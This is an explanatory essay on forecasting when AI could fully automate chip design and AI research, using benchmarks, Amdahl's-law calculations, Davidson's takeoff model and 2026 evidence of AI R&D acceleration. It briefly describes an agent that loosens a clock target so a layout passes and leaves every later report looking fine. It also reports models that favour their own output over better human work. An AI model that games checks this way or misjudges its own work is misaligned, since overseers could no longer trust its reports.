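The average, minimum and product of stage scores can give very different forecasts for a whole task. To find out which is most accurate, researchers need to test the same agent on single steps and on whole projects. *OpenLayout* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this for physical design, which turns a netlist into a layout. It tested single commands and short scripts first, then ten complete designs of 176 to about 1.5 million cells (small groups of gates).

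Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 19% of the single steps right on one of the two commercial layout programs. It got 60% with a system that looked up passages in the manuals. OpenLayout raised the score to 80% by giving the model written advice from experienced engineers and dividing the work among several agents, including one for debugging.

| System | Single steps | Setup | Floorplan | Power grid | Clean final layout |
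|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with manuals | 60% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – |
| OpenLayout | 80% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

"Clean" here means the final layout met its timing target and broke none of the factory's rules. With the manuals alone, the model produced no clean layouts because it failed to build a correct power grid for any of the ten designs.

This result rules out using the average or the minimum of the single-step scores to forecast how the system with manuals performs. If the system had a 60% chance of completing each design, the probability of ten failures would be about one in 10,000. Multiplying the success rates of the steps fits the results much better. Each stage consists of several commands, and if each command succeeded 60% of the time, a stage with two or three commands would succeed 22 to 36% of the time, close to the observed three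 in ten. Even if each stage succeeded 60% of the time, a whole design with eight stages would have less than a 2% chance of success.

Multiplying the success rates of single stages underestimates OpenLayout. Eight stages that each succeed 80% of the time would give a 17% chance of overall success, but six of ten layouts were clean, probably because OpenLayout could repair its mistakes. It used the design software an average of 53 times per project. An encryption circuit, for example, broke the factory's rules in 303 places after wiring and in none after the next stage. The retry formula for checked steps would give 60% if the system caught about three quarters of its failures. This comparison is rough because a single command is much smaller than a stage.

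When the success rate on single steps rose from 60% to 80%, the number of usable layouts rose from zero to six out of ten. This resembles the late jump we would expect if the success rates of single steps multiply. However, OpenLayout's ability to debug and go back also contributed, and ten designs are a small sample.

Design size also mattered. Six of the seven designs with fewer than 50,000 cells ended up breaking none of the factory's rules, while all three with more than 250,000 still broke some. Every design went through the same stages, so a fixed success rate per stage can't explain the difference. A forecaster would need separate stage scores for large chips, but most benchmarks use small ones. Even the layouts that broke no rules had not passed every signoff check, because OpenLayout can't yet compare the finished wiring with the netlist.

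The way a benchmark combines its scores also affects how far agents appear to be from completing a design. Wang and colleagues multiply the share of attempts that produce a correct design by the share that speed up an existing one, and the best agents score about 25 out of 100. An agent that succeeded half the time at each task would score 25, but it would score 50 if the two shares were averaged.

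### Is joining the stages a separate skill?

If an agent writes correct RTL 60% of the time and turns good RTL into a good layout 50% of the time, multiplying the two rates gives an expected success rate of 30% on whole projects. An actual rate of 15% would suggest that joining the stages is a difficult skill of its own, while 40% would suggest that working on the whole project helps, for instance because the agent can learn from a failed layout what was wrong with the RTL.

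In *CLOSER-Bench*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which the same agent would write RTL from a specification, turn supplied RTL into a layout, and do the whole job from specification to layout. All three tasks would use the same circuit and goals, and the agent would have the same total budget for the whole job as for the two halves combined. They have not yet run the comparison, and the circuit they built for it had not reached a final layout when they published. Nobody therefore knows how much of the low success rate on whole chips comes from joining the stages and how much from errors within them.

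The failures researchers describe suggest a separate skill. In IC-Atlas, agents had trouble with the effects of one stage on another, lost good versions of a design while trying to improve it, and failed to repair faults that the checks had already identified. Zhou and colleagues expect that an agent could know how to fix RTL and run layout software, yet fail because it wastes its budget on slow layout runs or never returns to an early decision. They also cite HSCO-Bench, which tests agents on joint hardware and software design up to a working FPGA, as evidence that joining stages creates new kinds of failure.

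An agent also has to keep its files and targets consistent. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) points out that a good handover between stages requires more than a script that runs without errors. Each stage has to be complete, its design limits have to carry over to the next stage, and the next stage has to use the file that passed the checks. For instance, if an agent loosens the clock target to make a layout pass and doesn't restore it, every later report can look fine although the chip is too slow.

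But some of these failures have little to do with judgement. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, tested three agent systems and four models on one small processor. (GDS is the file format for a finished layout.) Special instructions for chip design helped the agents with single steps but didn't make them finish reliably. One major cause of failure was that some commands work differently in another version or mode of the same program. A human engineer would spend an afternoon on such a problem, and a software company could remove it by giving agents a better interface.

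The difficulty of joining the stages may therefore come partly from a lack of skill and partly from poor tools. That makes it less likely to delay automation for many years, since OpenLayout improved greatly through written advice and a better division of work, without a change of model. Judging which stage to revisit looks harder, because both versions of Design Conductor struggled with it.

Verification may be another skill that is automated late. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues had three agents repair two known faults in a circuit that passes data between connections of different widths, and all three succeeded twice. The agents then had to write tests to expose 17 hidden faults in the same circuit. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 exposed all 17 in under 11 minutes. Another agent exposed one, and the third wrote tests that rejected the correct circuit. Each agent tried the second task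 only once, which is too few attempts to rank them. But the trial shows that agents equally good at repair can differ enormously at verification, and that one of them could already do a small verification task very well.

### Software and other complete projects

Software projects need no factory and are easy to correct, so they might show what happens when agents become more reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports new results for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

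At that rate, agents would reach tasks of 1,700 hours, about a year of one person's work, after about six more doublings, or in a little under two years. An 18-month chip project with 200 people takes about 500,000 hours of work, which is 14 doublings and a little over four years away. These dates are not reliable forecasts. METR's longest measurements are mostly of software tasks whose answers a program can check, and a 50% success rate would be far too low for a tape-out. People also do many parts of a large chip project in parallel, so a team of agents wouldn't need a horizon that long if it could divide the work and check the pieces.

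The Remote Labor Index measures autonomous completion more directly. It gives agents real freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

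The success rate rose more than 16-fold in 13 months, but the underlying improvement may have been much smaller. Suppose that serious errors occur independently and that any one of them ruins a project. Success rates of 2.5%, 21% and 41.3% then correspond to averages of 3.7, 1.6 and 0.9 serious errors per project. The average would have fallen only about fourfold, halving about every six months. Three more halvings would bring the success rate to about 90%.

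The calculation treats all projects as equally hard, although some are harder than others. The 41% may be mostly the easier ones. If so, the rest will take longer. Differences between projects also make the index rise more gradually than the success rate for any one kind of project.

Models can also earn high partial scores without fully completing any task. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, but no model met the standard on any task.

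Epoch AI's standard is demanding, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. The date of full automation therefore depends on the choice of standard. The same would be true in chip design, where a hobbyist's processor can be much worse than a commercial one.

The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores but were 17 points apart on this work, so benchmarks of separate abilities may miss something that whole tasks require. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, keep their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias checks its own designs poorly, and repeated attempts can't remove the bias because they all share it.

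### What companies leave to people

The products that chip companies use today automate less than the experimental agents do. Synopsys's DSO.ai, for example, searches for good settings for placement, wiring and the network that distributes the clock signal. Li and colleagues point out that such tools typically search within a range of settings and toward goals that people specify. The newer agents from Synopsys and its rivals can run more of the design process.

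OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-known chip whose designers used AI extensively, and it has gone further than Verkor's designs because OpenAI and Broadcom developed it as a real product. OpenAI said that AI cut the usual timeline in half, but didn't specify which steps people still did. Under Amdahl's law, AI could have made half of the work instant and left the rest unchanged, or made everything twice as fast. The speedup in design also depends on whether the timeline includes manufacturing. If an 18-month schedule fell to nine months and manufacturing still took six of them, design work shrank from 12 months to three. If the schedule covers only design, that work became twice as fast. Jalapeño is evidence of how much AI can speed up design when it assists people, but it doesn't show how often AI could have finished the chip alone.

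People still have to define the right answer, even in the autonomous experiments. Spike provided that definition for Verkor's first processor, and standard software libraries provided it for the adder and the encryption circuit. Wang and colleagues built an exact reference program for each of their circuits. A company designing a truly new product starts without such a program. Krishna and colleagues expect design teams to do more verification work early in a project so that the agent has a test to work towards. They also think that experienced architects will remain critical for guiding systems like theirs, and that teams combining the two could bring the most complex chips to tape-out in three to six months.

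Whether that forecast is right depends largely on human review. VerTQ took the agent 80 hours, a little over three days. If engineers then needed four weeks to review such a design, the total would be about 31 days, and an agent twice as fast would save less than two days. The only remedy Krishna and colleagues have found is for engineers to think through the main requirements in advance. This could reduce how many designs people have to review and send back, but someone still has to decide whether the final one is good enough.

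Companies have a strong reason to keep paying for that review. Suppose a failed tape-out costs $30 million and a review raises the chance of success from 70% to 90%. The review is then worth $6 million, not counting the months a second attempt would take. Having ten engineers review the design for three months, at $25,000 each per month, would cost $750,000. Even if the agent's designs already worked 98% of the time, a review that caught half of the remaining failures would be worth $300,000, enough to justify a smaller team. Agents could therefore be able to complete designs on their own for years before companies let them do so for their most expensive chips.

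An FPGA has no such cost, because an engineer can load a corrected design in minutes. Agents are therefore likely to work without human review on FPGAs first, then on small chips made with older and cheaper processes, and only much later on the most advanced processors.

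## When the machine being designed is AI itself

A better layout program makes the next chip easier to lay out, but it does little to help engineers automate verification. In AI research, the skills being automated, such as writing training code and interpreting experiments, are the ones that produce the next AI system, so each skill that AI takes over can speed up the automation of the rest. Good described this feedback loop for a machine that already surpassed people at everything, but it can start when machines have only some of the skills.

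### The ten skills with feedback

Suppose the ten equal skills in the earlier example are the skills of AI research. Automating each one takes one unit of research, the amount an unaided team does in a year. As before, a machine does each automated skill 100 times as fast as people, and people do the skills that aren't yet automated. If the team doesn't use the automated skills in its own research, it needs ten years to automate all ten.

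With feedback, research always runs at the current assisted speed. The first skill still takes a year. Research then runs 1.1 times as fast, so the second skill takes 0.90 years, and the sixth takes about half a year. Once machines have nine skills, research runs at 9.2 times its original speed, and the last skill takes 0.11 years, or about six weeks. All ten skills take 5.5 years, and the first five take four of those years. The number of hours saved rose steadily in the original example, but now it accelerates too.

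That assumes every skill is equally hard to automate. If teams start with the easiest skills, each one will need more research than the one before. The table shows what happens if the research needed rises by half or doubles with each skill.

| Research needed for each new skill | Years without feedback | Years with feedback | Ninth skill takes | Last skill takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | 10 | 5.5 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
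| 1.5 times the one before | 113 | 33 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Twice the one before | 1,023 | 212 | 53 | 56 |

The wait for the next skill shrinks only if automating the latest one sped up research by a larger factor than the difficulty rose. Under Amdahl's law, automating the first skill makes research 11% faster and automating the ninth makes it 91% faster, so the feedback starts weak and strengthens as more skills are automated. If difficulty rises by half at each step, the waits grow until the ninth skill and then get shorter. If difficulty doubles at each step, every wait is longer than the one before, but by a smaller percentage each time, and the last is only 5% longer than the ninth.

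Even after the last skill is automated, the pace of progress depends on whether AI research speeds up faster than it gets harder. If doubling the quality of AI algorithms also doubles the amount of research that AI can do, and the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research, it takes three quarters as long. If it needs three times as much, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down even though no people are involved.

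### A forecast from 2023

Davidson (2023), then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how such a race would go in reality. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* estimates the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the changes within a year if they prioritised it.

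Davidson ordered tasks by the *effective compute* needed to train an AI system that can do them:

effective compute = algorithm quality × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that reaches the same result with half the computing power doubles effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that the last task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the task at the 20% mark, though he considered anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. The tasks in between fall on a line between these two points.

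Human spending and research alone would raise effective compute about threefold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold rise would take eight years. Davidson then replaced this simple division with an economic model that tracks investment, research and automation. The results below come from that model.

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple division, no help from AI | 8 |
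| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with AI doing part of the research | 5 |
| Median over many uncertain inputs | 3 |

The last step shortens the forecast for two reasons. If AI that can do every task is fairly easy to train, the gap can't be very large, which rules out some of the slowest cases. AI research may also be easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already doing much of it when the measured period begins. The results vary widely, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and another tenth taking more than 12.5.

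Davidson modeled bottlenecks by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks low enough for the remaining human tasks to hold back research. In a post for a general audience, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast with AI doing 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast with AI doing 40%. Amdahl's law gives 1.25 and 1.67 if AI does those tasks instantly, so Davidson's guesses allow only slightly more substitution than Amdahl's law does. Even so, help from AI more than halved the modeled time to full automation, because the gains compound as AI takes over more of the work.

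### How well the forecast holds up

The result depends most on the 10,000-fold gap, which is hard to measure. One argument for a small gap is that human brains have about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times larger would need only about ten times as much computing power to train. The main argument for a large gap is that machines have strengths people lack, such as perfect memory and huge amounts of practice, and can use them to automate many tasks without coming close to automating the rest. Davidson notes that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked on farms, using methods that did not help automate the others.

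The second argument is more relevant to machine design. As Davidson points out, the comparison with chimpanzees places all minds on a single scale, whereas Toner's evidence suggests that AI's abilities are very uneven. A single scale makes the last task look like a somewhat harder version of the others. If the last task instead requires feedback that takes years to arrive, as chip architecture does, more effective compute may do little to bring its automation closer.

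Davidson lists several related limits. The model leaves out shortages of training data and of practice environments for AI, ignores delays between building an AI system and using it, and assumes that capability improves continuously with research. It also assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AI for every cognitive task with the methods of 2020. Davidson's median estimate of that amount was very high, at 10³⁶ calculations. With a median of 10³¹, Davidson's probability of getting from 20% to 100% in under a year would have been about 40% instead of about 25%.

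Davidson argues that companies may not have time to set up handovers between people and machines. They normally take decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do part of a job. If AI goes from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in a few years, they will leave the partial systems largely unused, and full automation will happen more suddenly.

Davidson expected AI to take over AI research before it took over the wider economy. That forecast has done well so far, since AI now writes most of the code at some leading laboratories while its effect on GDP is still small. The model's forecast of how long the final stretch will last remains untested.

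### What later models do with the last tasks

Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model also makes the share of tasks that AI can do depend on effective compute, and lets the user set the level needed for full automation. Its feedback loop works mainly through investment. Automation raises output, and investors put part of the extra output into chips and research, which leads to more automation. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the tasks that AI can't yet do limit growth. Investors in the model look ahead, so the prospect of automating the last tasks can raise spending years in advance, much as with the makers of the faster gun in AI Impacts' example. The model also makes very rapid investment more expensive, which spreads the building of data centres and factories over time.

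At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a model that instead covers the work inside an AI company. It separates coding from *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In the model, AI first takes over coding tasks one by one, and the predicted date when it can replace all of a company's programmers depends largely on METR's time horizons. From then on, research taste and computing power for experiments limit progress.

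In GATE, as in Davidson's model, full automation comes once there is enough effective compute to automate the hardest task. The AI Futures model includes a last task for coding, but it treats AI's taste as improving gradually, from worse than a typical researcher's to better than the best researcher's, so the effect of taste on progress builds up without a final step. This description is reasonable if taste is a matter of degree, but it would be misleading if choosing good experiments required one particular ability that AI lacked for years, such as recognising when a surprising result is an error.

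The share of research time that the model assigns to coding also matters. If coding took a third of a researcher's time, making it instant would make them 1.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law, and most of the loop's strength would come from the later improvement in taste. A forecaster can therefore agree with the group's date for automated coding and still expect much slower progress after it than the group does.

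### Experiments that take as long as before

AI research is limited by computing hardware as well as by skills. Researchers test ideas by training AI models on large clusters of chips, and writing the code in an hour instead of a week doesn't make the cluster run faster. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster engineering therefore just shifts the bottleneck to hardware and checking.

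If half of the original research time in the ten-skill example with equal difficulty goes to waiting for experiments, automating all ten skills takes 7.8 years instead of 5.5. The last skill takes 0.55 years instead of 0.11, because research can never run at more than twice its original speed.

Laboratories can partly replace computing power with more thinking, because researchers with more time can plan experiments better, run smaller ones or stop failing ones early. How far this can go matters greatly for the last skill. The next table assumes that half of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms and half from more and better chips, which keep improving at their usual rate. Progress on algorithms depends equally on research work and on computing power for experiments. Chips can't turn into researchers, so the figures use the formula for inputs that can't move.

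| | Speed of research work | Overall progress, elasticity 0.5 | Overall progress, elasticity near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skills automated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine skills automated | 9.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Ten skills automated | 100 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Automating the last skill makes the research work 11 times as fast in both cases. At an elasticity of 0.5, this raises the overall rate of progress by only 6%, because experiments already limit progress. At an elasticity near 1, it makes progress 2.7 times as fast. So the step that greatly speeds up a chip project could barely speed up AI progress if experiments are hard to replace. Automation could still have a larger effect later if it led to better chips or if companies bought more chips.

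### Factories set the pace for better chips

Automating chip design feeds back into AI because better chips provide more computing power, which helps researchers train better AI, which can design better chips. But each new chip still has to be manufactured. In the earlier example of a 24-month chip project, instant design still left six months of manufacturing, so the company could complete at most two generations a year, and only if it learned nothing from using one chip before starting the next.

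A new chip also has to replace the old ones. If AI designed a chip twice as fast as today's, and factories could replace a quarter of all AI chips each year, total computing power would rise by 25% in the first year. An algorithm that doubled the work done per calculation could run on every existing chip at once. Better algorithms can therefore feed back much faster than better chips. In Davidson's 2023 figures, algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year, while computing power per dollar took about two and a half years.

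Companies can get more computing power for a single training run without new factories by using a larger share of existing chips. If the largest run uses 1% of the world's AI chips, it can grow tenfold by using 10%. Davidson's fastest scenarios rely heavily on this. Once the share can't rise any further, growth depends on new factories, which take years to build, and on the specialised machines inside them. AI could eventually speed up building both, but that requires physical work, which AI is slower to take over.

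### What Google DeepMind found

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a July 2025 workshop, describes two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers saw it as a step toward full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. In 2026 companies began to publish evidence that can be compared with both views.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

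Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters or more of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person, so at least 79% were mostly AI's work but still needed that help.

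These figures fit the early and middle parts of the ten-skill example, but they don't show how long the guidance takes. The 88% includes both engineers who correct an AI agent twice in five minutes and engineers who spend a whole afternoon guiding it. Code is also only part of the research. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that speeding up engineering 1.6-fold speeds up AI progress overall by a factor of only about 1.15. Under Amdahl's law, engineering would then account for about a third of what determines the pace, and even instant engineering would make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

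On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He used the term to cover AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, though it can also mean AI that builds them alone. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

Both statements could be true, because AI can be a major factor in the laboratory's work without having made progress significantly faster than the old trend, especially if each improvement takes more research than the last. Frequent releases are also weak evidence of acceleration, since a company can release several versions of similar ability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which would raise capability even without help from AI. The October report is better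 evidence because it addressed acceleration directly, though AI's effect on the pace of progress may have grown since.

### A different result at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points to a larger effect. It reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though it adds that AI can't yet develop its own successor. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if half of the original work was not coding, and researchers needed a fixed amount of code for each unit of the other work, even instant coding would only let them do twice as much of everything, so they would have no use for more than twice the code. Eightfold output therefore suggests that extra code can replace some of the other work, that AI has also sped up the other work, or that much of the new code has little value.

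METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides a more direct measure. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 people. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

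The evidence that outsiders can check does not fully support this conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The main public measure is an index of benchmark scores that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other analyses of the index give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no other change of pace, and that the case for continued acceleration depends on models Anthropic has not released.

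Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from the doubling to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. If algorithms provide half of all progress and the other half continues as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's role, Cotra used a range of two to three. She then assumed that research work and experiments matter equally and have an elasticity of 1, which means research work must speed up by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she settled on about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

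This estimate depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, with equal shares, algorithms could never improve more than twice as fast without extra computing power for experiments, however much AI helped. A true doubling in the speed of overall progress would therefore be evidence that laboratories can work around a shortage of experiments better than O'Shei expects. But if the true speedup is nearer 1.4 times, the same ninefold or tenfold help for researchers fits an elasticity of 0.5. METR's range includes both speedups. In the table above, automating the last skill would make progress 2.7 times as fast in the first case and 6% faster in the second.

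*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined bottlenecks and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That favours the higher elasticity, but Anthropic redacted the details. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. So people still supply some essential skill, even at the company with the strongest evidence of feedback.

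The two companies' results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic may have better AI for research or use it more fully, and each company measured progress with its own index. Both indexes leave out much of what AI research requires. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, which tests AI on machine learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If feedback mainly speeds up skills with easily checked answers, it will do more to hasten the automation of skills that were already ahead than of those that will be automated last.
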